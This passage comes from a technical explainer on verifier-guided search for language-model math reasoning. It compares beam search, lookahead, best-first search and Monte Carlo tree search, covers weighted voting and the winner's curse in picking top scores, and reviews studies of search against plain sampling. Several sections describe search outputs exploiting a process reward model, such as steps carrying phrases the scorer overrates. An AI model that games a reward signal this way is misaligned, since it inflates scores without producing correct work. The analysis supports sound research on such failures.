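The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the scores affect the number of continuations each partial solution gets. At $T = 0.2$, the setting Hooper and colleagues used, a partial solution scored 0.9 gets about 2.7 times as many continuations as one scored 0.7. Beam search might have dropped the lower-scored one.

Searches with more varied branches need more memory. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and branches with the same beginning can share them. Hooper and colleagues ran beam search, DVTS and REBASE at a width of 256. All three did a similar amount of arithmetic, but REBASE took much longer because its branches shared less. Their method, ETS, drops branches that merely rephrase another, such as two first steps that both define average speed as distance over time. It used 1.8 times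 less of this memory than REBASE and ran 1.4 times faster, at about the same accuracy.

### Looking further before each cut

*Lookahead search* gives the PRM more of the solution to judge by writing further before each cut:

1. Generate N candidates, as in beam search.
2. From each candidate, let the generator write up to k further steps, stopping early if the solution ends.
3. Score the result with the PRM and assign that score to the original candidate.
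4. Keep the N/M best candidates and discard the extra steps.
5. Sample M next steps for each survivor and repeat from step 2.

In Snell and colleagues' version, the generator always picks its most likely next token during step 2, which removes random variation from the scores. Beam search is lookahead search with k = 0.

Each candidate now requires generating k + 1 steps instead of one, so Snell and colleagues count the total as N × (k + 1) samples. With N = 16 and k = 3, the search counts as 64 complete solutions. A ten-step problem actually takes a little less, 544 steps instead of 640, because fewer than three steps remain to look ahead to near the end.

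The method makes sense if the PRM is more accurate later in a solution. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found some evidence for this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and its matching PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

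Looking ahead to the end of each solution improves the cuts only modestly. Yu and colleagues tested this with an *outcome-supervised value model* (OVM), a verifier that learns from final answers but scores partial solutions by their chance of reaching a correct one. When they completed each candidate once and scored the finished solution instead of the partial one, the share of cuts that kept at least one viable partial solution rose by 1.7 points on MATH and 1.8 on GSM8K. On a ten-step problem, completing every candidate requires generating five and a half times as much text as plain beam search. Snell and colleagues found that, at the same total budget, lookahead generally did worse than methods that generate less text per step.

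Lookahead still depends on the PRM. If the generator continues from the averaged speeds to a neat "45 km/h" and the PRM scores that ending highly, the faulty first step gets a high score under lookahead too.

### Searches that can go back

Beam search, DVTS and lookahead all discard partial solutions for good. *Greedy best-first search* keeps them on a list:

1. Start a list that contains only the problem.
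2. Take the highest-scored item off the list and sample K next steps from it.
3. Score the new partial solutions and add them to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a solution ends or the budget runs out.

If the continuations of step A all score below step B, best-first search switches to B. This switching can keep it from finishing. Cinquin and colleagues found that best-first search reached a finished solution only 53% of the time, although it generated about eight times as many tokens as best-of-8. To finish, a solution has to rank first in an ever longer list at every step, and short partial solutions with inflated scores probably kept ranking higher.

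*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) bases its choices on averages over many attempts. It repeats four phases until the budget runs out:

1. **Selection.** Start at the problem and move down the tree step by step, favouring branches with high average scores and branches with few visits, until reaching a partial solution that has no continuations yet.
2. **Expansion.** Sample next steps from it and add them to the tree.
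3. **Rollout.** Let the generator finish the solution from a new step.
4. **Backpropagation.** Score the result, and update the visit count and average score of every step on the path back to the problem.

A common selection rule, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, set out, picks the next step $y'$ with the largest value of

$$v(y') + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n(y') + 1}}$$

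where $v(y')$ is the step's average score, $n(y')$ the number of visits to it, $n$ the number of visits to the partial solution before it, and $c$ a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited the problem 20 times, step A 15 times with an average of 0.70, and step B four times with an average of 0.50. With $c = 1$, A gets 0.70 + 0.43 = 1.13 and B gets 0.50 + 0.77 = 1.27, so the search tries B next. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, and unless its average rises, the search soon goes back to A.

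Versions of MCTS differ in what they score. Cinquin and colleagues score only the finished solutions from the rollouts, so the PRM never scores a partial solution directly. The tree search of Xu and colleagues skips the rollout and passes the score of the new partial solution up the tree. This takes less compute, but the search then relies on the PRM's scores for partial solutions, which are its least reliable.

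The main objection to tree search is the amount of computation it needs. With four continuations per step, a full tree has about a million ten-step solutions (4 to the tenth power), so a search with limited compute mostly explores the first few steps. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, MCTS generated 894 million tokens, compared with 82 million for best-of-8 and about 200 million for a beam search with 24 candidates per round. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, MCTS used 2.8 to 4.3 times as many tokens as best-of-N.

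To address this, Xu and colleagues limit each depth to W partial solutions. Once a depth is full, the search may extend only partial solutions at that depth or deeper. The tree then grows in proportion to the length of the solution. With W = 16 and ten steps, it has at most 160 partial solutions plus the finished ones. Token use was between 82% and 141% of best-of-N's. But the cap also limits backtracking, because the search can't extend partial solutions at depths above a full one. An optional rule frees some space by deleting the relatives of each finished solution.

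### How often the scores decide

The methods cost different amounts largely because they call on the verifier at different times:

| Method | When scores decide something | Can the search undo a wrong rejection? | Steps written for N = 16 and ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Once, among finished solutions | It rejects nothing before the end | 160 |
| Beam search | After every step | No | 160 |
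| DVTS | After every step, within each subtree | No, but other subtrees continue | 160 |
| Lookahead, k = 3 | After every step, with scores from up to three steps later | No | 544 |
| Best-first search | Before every expansion | Yes, until it stops | Depends on the scores |
| MCTS | On every pass down the tree | Yes, until the budget runs out | Depends on the budget |

Searches often fail because they discard viable partial solutions and cannot return to them. Yu and colleagues examined failed beam searches with 64 candidates and eight survivors, using their OVM as the scorer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the candidates at some step included a viable partial solution but the search kept none. In the rest, the generator had produced nothing viable to keep.

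These shares may overstate the verifier's part, because Yu and colleagues counted a candidate as viable if any of 4 or 16 rollouts from it succeeded, the same lenient rule used for hard labels. Dropping a candidate that succeeds in only one of 16 rollouts is often reasonable.

Beam search can fail even when the scores are exact, because the right first step gets a low score if most of its continuations fail. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which the scores are exact averages over the possible continuations, but beam search still drops every partial solution with the right first step by the halfway point. Avoiding this would require keeping a number of partial solutions that grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

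Best-of-N doesn't reject any solution early, so *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests it for problems where early signs are a poor guide to the outcome. However, it still wastes text by continuing solutions after a mistake.

Backtracking helps only when later scores expose the mistake. If the PRM still scores a branch highly at every step after a persuasive error, those scores won't lead a tree search to leave it, and each new selection may pick another overrated step.

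### Choosing among the finished solutions

At the end of any of these searches, the program has several finished solutions and must give one answer. It can take the solution with the *highest score*, or hold a *majority vote*, which ignores the scores and takes the most common answer. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and takes the answer with the largest total:

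$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of solution $i$ and $r_i$ its score. The three rules can disagree completely. Suppose eight solutions to the van problem come out like this:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 3 | 1.65 |
| 45 km/h | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 90 km/h | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

The highest-scoring solution adds the two speeds and gets 90 km/h. The majority vote gives 45 km/h. Only the weighted vote gives the correct answer, 40 km/h. An answer needs both agreement and strong scores to win that vote, so a single overrated solution can't easily beat several decent ones.

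Hugging Face found that in best-of-N, a weighted vote consistently beat picking the highest-scoring solution, and by more as N grew. How much the selection rule matters depends on the PRM. In Liu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, which used the last step's score, a PRM from the Skywork series reached 84.4% with the highest-scoring solution, 86.8% with a majority vote and 87.0% with a weighted vote. With the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on judge-filtered labels, all three rules gave 87.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the filtering, which they say made high scores more trustworthy.

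Search methods still differ in how they choose the final answer. The beam search in *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) returns the highest-scored finished solution, while *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also tests a version that ends in a plain majority vote.

Voting is less informative after a beam search than after independent sampling. A majority vote works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones give different answers. If all 16 solutions descend from the same faulty first step, they may all give 45 km/h because of that mistake. Weighting the votes by PRM score helps little, since every solution has already survived nine cuts based on those scores and their scores are probably all high. Separate subtrees make the votes more independent, but the same PRM guides every subtree and can score the same error highly in each.

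## Choosing the width: how picking the highest score can pick errors

A search can compare as few as four candidates in each round or as many as 256. A larger pool is more likely to contain a viable partial solution, but it also gives the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

### Why the top score is too high

Write a candidate's score as its true quality plus an error:

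$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Even if the errors average zero, the top score is too high on average, because a candidate can reach the top by being good or by getting an error in its favor, and most winners have some of both. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top score exceeds the true quality by an average of 1.03σ with four candidates, 1.77σ with 16, 2.34σ with 64 and 2.83σ with 256. This excess keeps growing as more candidates are added, but more and more slowly.

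Economists call this the winner's curse. Researchers who study managers' decisions have also called it post-decision surprise and the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as an instance of regression to the mean.

The highest-scoring candidate can be overrated and still be the best choice available. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses a formula from animal breeding to split that candidate's lead over the average into quality and scoring error. If quality and error are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, σ, half of the lead is quality. The best of 16 candidates then scores about 2.5σ above average, of which 1.25σ is quality and 1.25σ is error. The best of 256 scores about 4σ above average, with 2σ of each, so the larger pool gives a more misleading score but a better candidate.

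### A formula for the largest useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate when a search should stop widening. They consider $n$ candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The correct candidate is better than the others by a quality gap $\Delta$, and every score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, which averages zero. The wrong candidates get $n-1$ draws, and the search sees the luckiest. For large pools, the best wrong score exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by about

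$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

Dalal and colleagues expect search to help as long as this bias is smaller than $\Delta$. Solving for $n$ gives the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In their version of beam search, each of $k$ partial solutions gets $k$ continuations. The pool therefore has $k^2$ candidates, so the largest useful width is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down.

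| Quality gap divided by noise, Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The pool size grows exponentially in the square of Δ/σ, so a slightly better scorer supports a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

They describe the formula as cautious because real pools often contain several correct candidates, and because beam search keeps $k$ candidates, so it loses even a single correct candidate only if at least $k$ wrong ones outscore it. The square-root approximation adds more caution because it overestimates the bias for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bias of 2.33σ, but the exact value is 1.74σ. Using exact values, a Δ/σ of 2.33 would allow a pool of about 60 instead of 16.

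Dalal and colleagues expect performance to degrade beyond $\hat n$, but their theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem gives an upper limit on the chance of picking a wrong candidate, and at $\hat n$ that limit reaches 100%, so it rules nothing out. Showing that some wrong candidate usually outscores the correct one wouldn't prove degradation either, because a random pick from the same pool would usually be wrong too.

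### Equal noise can't push search below chance

Picking the highest score can still beat picking at random when the pool is far larger than the formula allows. With one correct candidate in a pool of 16 and Δ/σ = 1, the formula allows a pool of only 2.6, but the correct candidate gets the top score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

What happens in larger pools depends on whether the additional candidates include any correct ones. In the model used by Dalal and colleagues there is always exactly one, however large the pool. A real generator produces correct candidates at some rate, so a larger pool contains more of them. The table shows both cases with Δ/σ = 1:

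| Candidates | One correct in total: random pick | One correct in total: top score | One in 16 correct: random pick | One in 16 correct: top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 6% | 26% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 11% | 6% | 36% |
| 256 | 0.4% | 4% | 6% | 47% |

Picking the highest-scoring candidate beats picking one at random in every row. In the realistic case, where correct candidates keep appearing at a steady rate, widening the pool keeps helping even with this noisy scorer.

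This holds generally. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N never gets worse as N grows if the errors are normal and independent of quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds that accuracy approaches 100% as N grows when the scores of right and wrong answers are normal with equal variance and right answers have the higher mean. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are rare enough and true quality has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises true quality without limit.

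When extreme errors are more common, picking the highest score works less well, but accuracy doesn't end up below chance. Gui and colleagues show that with Laplace noise, which has extreme values more often than normal noise, accuracy levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, it rises, peaks and then falls back towards that of a random pick, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality.

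An experiment with random errors showed the same pattern. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took an exact grader for GSM8K answers, flipped a share of its verdicts at random, and used the result to choose among 32 solutions per problem from a small generator. With no flips, the chosen solution was right on 77.2% of problems. Flipping 10% of the verdicts reduced this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 28.7%. With half the verdicts flipped, accuracy was 21.1%, about the same as the 20.9% from generating a single answer with no selection.

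Joo and Klabjan ran a similar experiment on a real step-by-step search, adding independent normal noise to a PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. The accuracy of ordinary PRM-guided beam search fell by a relative 12.7% when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and by 16.9% when the standard deviation was 3. If the original scores lay between 0 and 1, as PRM scores usually do, the larger noise would have made the ranking close to random. The search still kept most of its accuracy because the generator solved many of these problems without the PRM's help.

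### Errors that favour wrong steps

Search does worse than chance only if the errors favour wrong candidates in some way, such as by making their scores more variable. In the pool of 16 with Δ/σ = 1, doubling the noise on only the wrong candidates reduces the success rate from 26% to 4%, below the 6% of a random pick. The wrong candidates still score lower on average, but the search picks the highest score, and the wider variation makes it more likely that a wrong candidate has it.

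Yano and colleagues calculate roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one. If right answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and $\sigma_w$ is larger, this happens near

$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

This has the same form as Dalal and colleagues' formula, but the *difference* between the two spreads replaces the noise. When the spreads are equal, $n^\star$ is infinite and there is no downturn.

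Wrong answers often have the wider spread of scores. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, using several reward models that judge finished solutions. In 71% of the cases they tabulated, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger variance. This may be because right solutions to a problem resemble each other, while wrong ones range from gibberish to nearly right.

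But the condition gives little indication of how many samples it takes before accuracy starts to fall. On GSM8K solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their average figures imply an $n^\star$ of about 20 for a reward model called RAMO and at least billions for one of the Skywork reward models. For the four reward models whose accuracy they tabulate over all problems, best-of-N was still improving at 8,192 samples, though it declined on some individual problems. The variance condition is therefore more a reason to check for a downturn than a prediction that one will occur at a practical number of samples.

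The other way for errors to favour wrong candidates is an exploit. Suppose 1% of candidate steps carry a feature that makes them outscore every honest step, such as a phrase that the PRM associates with sound reasoning. A pool of four contains such a step only 4% of the time. Suppose also that the exploited steps are wrong, and that the honest ones are like those in the table above, with one in 16 correct and Δ/σ = 1:

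| Candidates | Pool contains an exploit | Top score is correct, no exploits | Top score is correct, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| 64 | 47% | 36% | 19% |
| 256 | 92% | 47% | 4% |

A random pick is right 6% of the time, so picking the highest score is much better than picking at random with 16 candidates and worse with 256. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall. In this example, exploits cause it even though they make up only one candidate in a hundred. As the pool grows, selection among the other candidates improves more and more slowly, while the chance that the pool includes an exploit approaches 100%.

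Running more rounds has nearly the same effect as enlarging the pool. Ten rounds of 16 candidates produce 160 candidates, and the chance that at least one contains the exploit is about 80%. If the search keeps four candidates per round, one exploited step takes only one of the four places at first, but its continuations can fill all four in the next round if the exploit keeps raising their scores.

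### Why a rare exploit is hard to see beforehand

Gui and colleagues express the accuracy of best-of-N in a form that shows how narrow a part of the scorer's behaviour matters. Rank all possible solutions to a problem by score, so that $u = 0$ is the lowest-scored and $u = 1$ the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the chance that a solution at rank $u$ is correct. Then

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

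The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores as N grows. With N = 64, nearly half of it lies on the top 1%. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning some higher-scored solutions are less likely to be right than lower-scored ones.

An ordinary test of a verifier averages over the whole range of $u$, so a defect at the very top barely affects the result. In one of their simulations, the scorer ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time, but best-of-N accuracy still declined. They also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores can change accuracy by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$. For an exploit in one candidate out of a thousand, the limit is 3 percentage points at N = 32 and 63 points at N = 1,000.

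This limits what we can learn from a small trial. Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing beam widths of one and two on a few problems with known answers, and not widening further if two is no better. That would expose a useless scorer, but a width of two gives only four candidates per round, too few to include a rare exploit often. Gui and colleagues recommend collecting a pool of scored solutions with known answers and estimating $Q$ from it. One pool is enough to calculate the expected accuracy at every N up to its size, and they recommend never assuming that accuracy will keep rising beyond that.

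They ran this check on public data with 32 solutions per problem, for 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of solutions were correct less often than the task average. All six were in code generation and none in mathematics. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary best-of-N with 32 solutions. However, these reward models judged finished solutions, and step-by-step search optimizes harder against a scorer than a single choice among 32 does.

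Yu and colleagues studied the first round of such a search, with pools of up to 256 first steps. Larger pools contained a viable candidate for more problems. But the share of problems for which the verifier kept a viable candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell, depending on the verifier and the problems. Equal independent noise in the scores wouldn't cause a fall, so at least some of these verifiers probably gave high scores to particular kinds of wrong step.

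### Perplexity and a PRM at widths of one to four

Dalal and colleagues tested their account on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran beam search at widths one to four, so the largest pool had 16 candidates. At width one there is no selection, and the generator writes one step after another.

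They compared two scorers. One was *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Each generator scored its own text, and less surprising text got a higher score. The other was the rollout-trained PRM of Wang and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
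|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity, the search didn't improve Qwen's score and lowered the other two models' scores by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With the PRM, it raised every model's score, by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. Each of these gains is about twice its standard error. The losses with perplexity are less certain, since neither reaches twice its standard error.

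The comparison clearly shows that the scorer can determine whether search is worth running, but it is much weaker evidence for the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. They inferred the largest useful width from the results (one for perplexity and at least four for the PRM), and almost any pair of a poor scorer and a decent one would have fitted the formula. They didn't test the PRM at widths large enough to reach the predicted downturn, because one subject at width four already took about a week on a single GPU. A proper test would estimate $\Delta/\sigma$ from labelled steps and then check whether accuracy peaks at the width the formula predicts.

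If the losses with perplexity are real, they are also evidence against the assumption of equal noise, because under that assumption selection shouldn't do worse than a single sample. Perplexity may well systematically favor fluent, generic or repetitive steps, which are easy for a language model to predict whether or not they are correct.

Dalal and colleagues also examined individual searches by Mistral on high-school biology, with perplexity as the scorer. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the two best candidates scored within 0.1 of each other. In one case, the search dropped a correct partial solution for a wrong one that led by 0.009. Margins this small are a sign that the scorer can barely separate the candidates, and they are easy to check without an answer key. They don't reveal exploits, though, because an exploited step may win by a wide margin.

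In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the width-four search was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the higher score. This proves less than it seems to, because we would expect a search for high scores to end with higher scores than a single sample, whether or not its answers are right.

### How the risk builds up over a solution

Joo and Klabjan analyse the whole sequence of choices in a PRM-guided search. They begin with greedy search, which keeps one partial solution per round. Suppose a round produces $N^\star$ viable candidates and $N^-$ non-viable ones. Each score is the true value plus a fixed bias and independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the noise is added, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. Then for any number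 $\lambda$,

$$P(\text{search keeps a non-viable candidate}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

The inequality comes from drawing a line at a height $\lambda$ above the best viable candidate's score before noise. All the viable candidates stay below this line with probability at least $\Phi(\lambda/\sigma)^{N^\star}$. The expression in brackets is the smallest possible probability that some non-viable candidate scores above it. When both happen, a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one, and the search keeps it. The inequality holds for every $\lambda$, so we can choose the one that gives the largest lower bound on the risk.

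The two exponents show why a weak generator makes failure more likely. It produces fewer viable candidates, so there are fewer chances for one to score highly, and more non-viable candidates, any of which may score highly by error. With Γ/σ = 1 and one viable candidate in 16, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 49%. If all the viable candidates are equally good and so are all the non-viable ones, the actual rate is 74%, the complement of the 26% above. With eight viable candidates in 16 and an equally noisy scorer, the minimum is 4% and the actual rate is 12%.

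A larger pool does reduce a different risk, that the generator produces no viable candidate. If each candidate is viable with probability 1/16, a pool of 16 has no viable candidate 36% of the time, and a pool of 64 only 1.6% of the time. Joo and Klabjan's second theorem adds this risk to the risk of a bad choice. Widening the pool helps if the gain in viable candidates outweighs the added chances for a non-viable one to score highest.

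Keeping more candidates reduces this risk. A beam that keeps $w$ candidates loses every viable one only if at least $w$ non-viable candidates outscore them all. In the example with one viable candidate in 16, keeping only the top-scoring candidate loses the viable one 74% of the time, and keeping the top four loses it 39% of the time.

The risks compound over the steps. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable partial solution at each step, it still has one after 20 steps only 36% of the time. At 1% per step, the figure is 82%. Mistakes compound in the same way in ordinary sampling. A generator that makes a fatal mistake in 20% of its steps completes 20 steps without one only about 1% of the time, so search can fail often over a long solution and still be a large improvement over sampling.

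These results assume that the noise is independent across candidates, and Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that this doesn't cover every error a verifier makes. Sixteen candidates may include ten rewordings of the same faulty step. If the PRM overrates that step, it will probably overrate all ten, and keeping four candidates instead of one offers little protection because the rewordings can take all four places. A shared error is harmless if the PRM underrates every candidate in a pool by the same amount, because the ranking doesn't change. Joo and Klabjan address shared errors separately, with a search method that favours variety among the candidates it keeps.

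They also treat the loss of the last viable candidate as final. That is accurate for beam search with a generator that never repairs its mistakes, but not for tree search, which can backtrack. The distinction between viable and non-viable is also less useful when the generator can notice its errors. If it can write "that was wrong" and start again, almost every partial solution is viable, so $N^-$ is close to zero and the guaranteed risk nearly vanishes. The search could still spend most of its budget on partial solutions that rarely recover.

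## Checking that search beats plain sampling

Whether a search is worth running depends on errors in the scorer that nobody knows in advance, so it has to be tested against plain sampling. Several groups have done this for PRM-guided search and reached different conclusions, partly because they used different scorers and partly because they held different factors equal between the two methods.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

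Search and plain sampling should be compared at equal computation, including the computation used by the scorer. Many comparisons match only the number of solutions. But computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a PRM can easily use more than the small generator it guides. Suppose a generator with 1 billion parameters writes 16 solutions of ten steps each, and a PRM with 7 billion parameters reads them. If the generator uses one unit of computation per step, it uses 160 units in total and the PRM uses at least 1,120. A majority vote needs no PRM, so it could use the same 1,280 units to sample 128 solutions. If the PRM has to reread each partial solution from the start after every step, the search uses 6,320 units, enough for a majority vote over 632 solutions.

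*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* deals with this by counting the generator's and the scorer's compute in the same unit, one pass through a model of that size for one candidate. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) convert every model call into dollars, pricing the text a model reads and the text it writes separately.

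Whether tree search beats best-of-N can depend on whether you measure computation or running time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) the most accurate of four methods when computation was plentiful. When they measured running time instead, best-of-N led as long as time was short. Best-of-N can generate all its solutions at once, while a tree search has to wait for scores before the next steps can be chosen.

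Both methods should also choose their final answer by the same rule. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran MCTS on 200 problems and chose among the finished solutions either by majority vote or by highest score. The vote did better on easy problems and worse on hard ones. So if one method ends with a vote and the other with the highest score, the comparison can't separate the effect of the search from that of the selection rule.

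Results should also be split by difficulty, because an average can hide opposite effects. Snell and colleagues sorted the 500 problems of MATH-500 into five equal groups by how often their generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Liu and colleagues objected that equal groups work poorly for some generators. For example, Qwen2.5 72B solves 76% of these problems more than 80% of the time, so even its middle group is easy. Liu and colleagues instead used fixed thresholds, counting a problem as easy if the generator solves it at least half the time and hard if it succeeds less than 10% of the time.

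Finally, a comparison should report accuracy separately from *coverage*, the share of problems for which a method generates at least one correct solution. Accuracy is the share for which the method's final answer is correct, so it can't exceed coverage.

A search can have lower coverage than plain sampling but higher accuracy. Suppose a generator gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. With 32 samples, coverage is close to 100% because at least one sample is almost certainly right, but a majority vote will usually pick the wrong answer. If a search picks a viable first step four times out of five and always finishes correctly from there, its coverage and accuracy are both 80%.

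The gap between the two measures is still large. Buvanesh and colleagues had models judge 128 of their own solutions per problem, and their best method's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Repeating the judgements made the rankings more consistent but did not make them correct. They estimate that 91% to 99% of the ranking error that would remain after unlimited repetition comes from pairs of solutions that the model consistently misjudges.

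### A lead at small budgets that fades at large ones

Snell and colleagues met several of these conditions. They compared best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search with a PaLM 2 generator and a PRM trained on that generator's own rollouts, at budgets of up to 256 solutions. Every method chose its final answer by the same weighted vote. For beam search, they tried both four continuations per survivor and a number that grew with the square root of the budget. For lookahead search, they tried one and three extra steps.

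Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead generally did worse than both.

Results split by difficulty are more informative than the average. On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group, where the generator rarely produces a correct solution for the scorer to choose.

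Snell and colleagues think the diminishing returns come from exploitation of the PRM, and they found repetitive and oddly short solutions that support this. They also blame exploitation for lookahead's poor results, since lookahead optimizes the PRM's scores hardest. But the extra computation lookahead needs, which they also mention, could account for much of the result. With three steps of lookahead, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates per round, so lookahead is being compared with a beam search four times as wide.

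Lookahead should do about as well as a beam search with the same number of candidates if it only wastes computation, and worse if it exploits the PRM. Snell and colleagues discuss the methods only at equal budgets, so lookahead's low ranking is weak evidence of exploitation.

The decline on easy problems is better evidence, because it shows a single method getting worse as its budget grows. Lost variety doesn't explain it well. With four continuations for each partial solution it keeps, beam search keeps one at a budget of 4 and 64 at a budget of 256, so the larger search should have more variety. Scoring errors that favour particular kinds of wrong step would produce this decline. Their damage would be most visible on easy problems, because the generator would usually have solved those without help.

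Since the best method depends on difficulty, Snell and colleagues also tried choosing the method separately for each difficulty group. They made the choice on one half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other. With a budget of 16, this nearly matched best-of-N with 64. However, sorting a problem into its group took 2,048 samples, eight times the largest search budget, and they counted neither these samples nor the PRM's compute. The fourfold saving therefore shows how much an accurate estimate of difficulty could save if it took little compute, but someone would still have to find such an estimate.

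The study covers one generator, one PRM and one set of problems. Its setup also favoured search, because the PRM was trained on output from the same generator it guided.

### Measuring coverage instead of accuracy

Yu and colleagues found a much sharper reversal when they ran beam search with two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH-500. Some searches used an outcome-supervised value model (OVM) and others used a PRM trained on the rollout labels of *Math-Shepherd*. They compared the coverage of the finished solutions with that of the same number of independent samples, and averaged the results over three runs.

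With a single finished solution, PRM-guided search on GSM8K was more than 20 points ahead of sampling. At 16 solutions sampling had overtaken it, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH-500 the deficit at 32 was about 20 points with the OVM and nearly 30 with the PRM. The next table gives search's lead over sampling with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage, at each of the five difficulty levels that MATH assigns:

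| Verifier and number of finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| OVM, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search did even worse on kinds of problems missing from the training data. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of training, the OVM's deficit on Level 5 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The PRM's deficit was already large and barely changed.

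The comparison does not give the two methods equal computation. The search generated eight times as much text per finished solution, which may explain part of its lead in the first and third rows, and best-of-8 would have been a fairer baseline. At 32 solutions, the search had the same advantage but still did worse.

These results differ from those of Snell and colleagues, who found that search hurt on easy problems and helped on harder ones. Much of the difference probably comes from measuring coverage rather than accuracy. On an easy problem, 32 solutions nearly always include a right one under either method, so search can't fall far behind on coverage. If the generator solves a problem only 5% of the time, 32 independent samples have a coverage of 81%, and a search that commits to a few openings can lose most of that. Much of this loss might not affect accuracy, because a verifier or a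 vote would often have missed the one or two right solutions among the 32.

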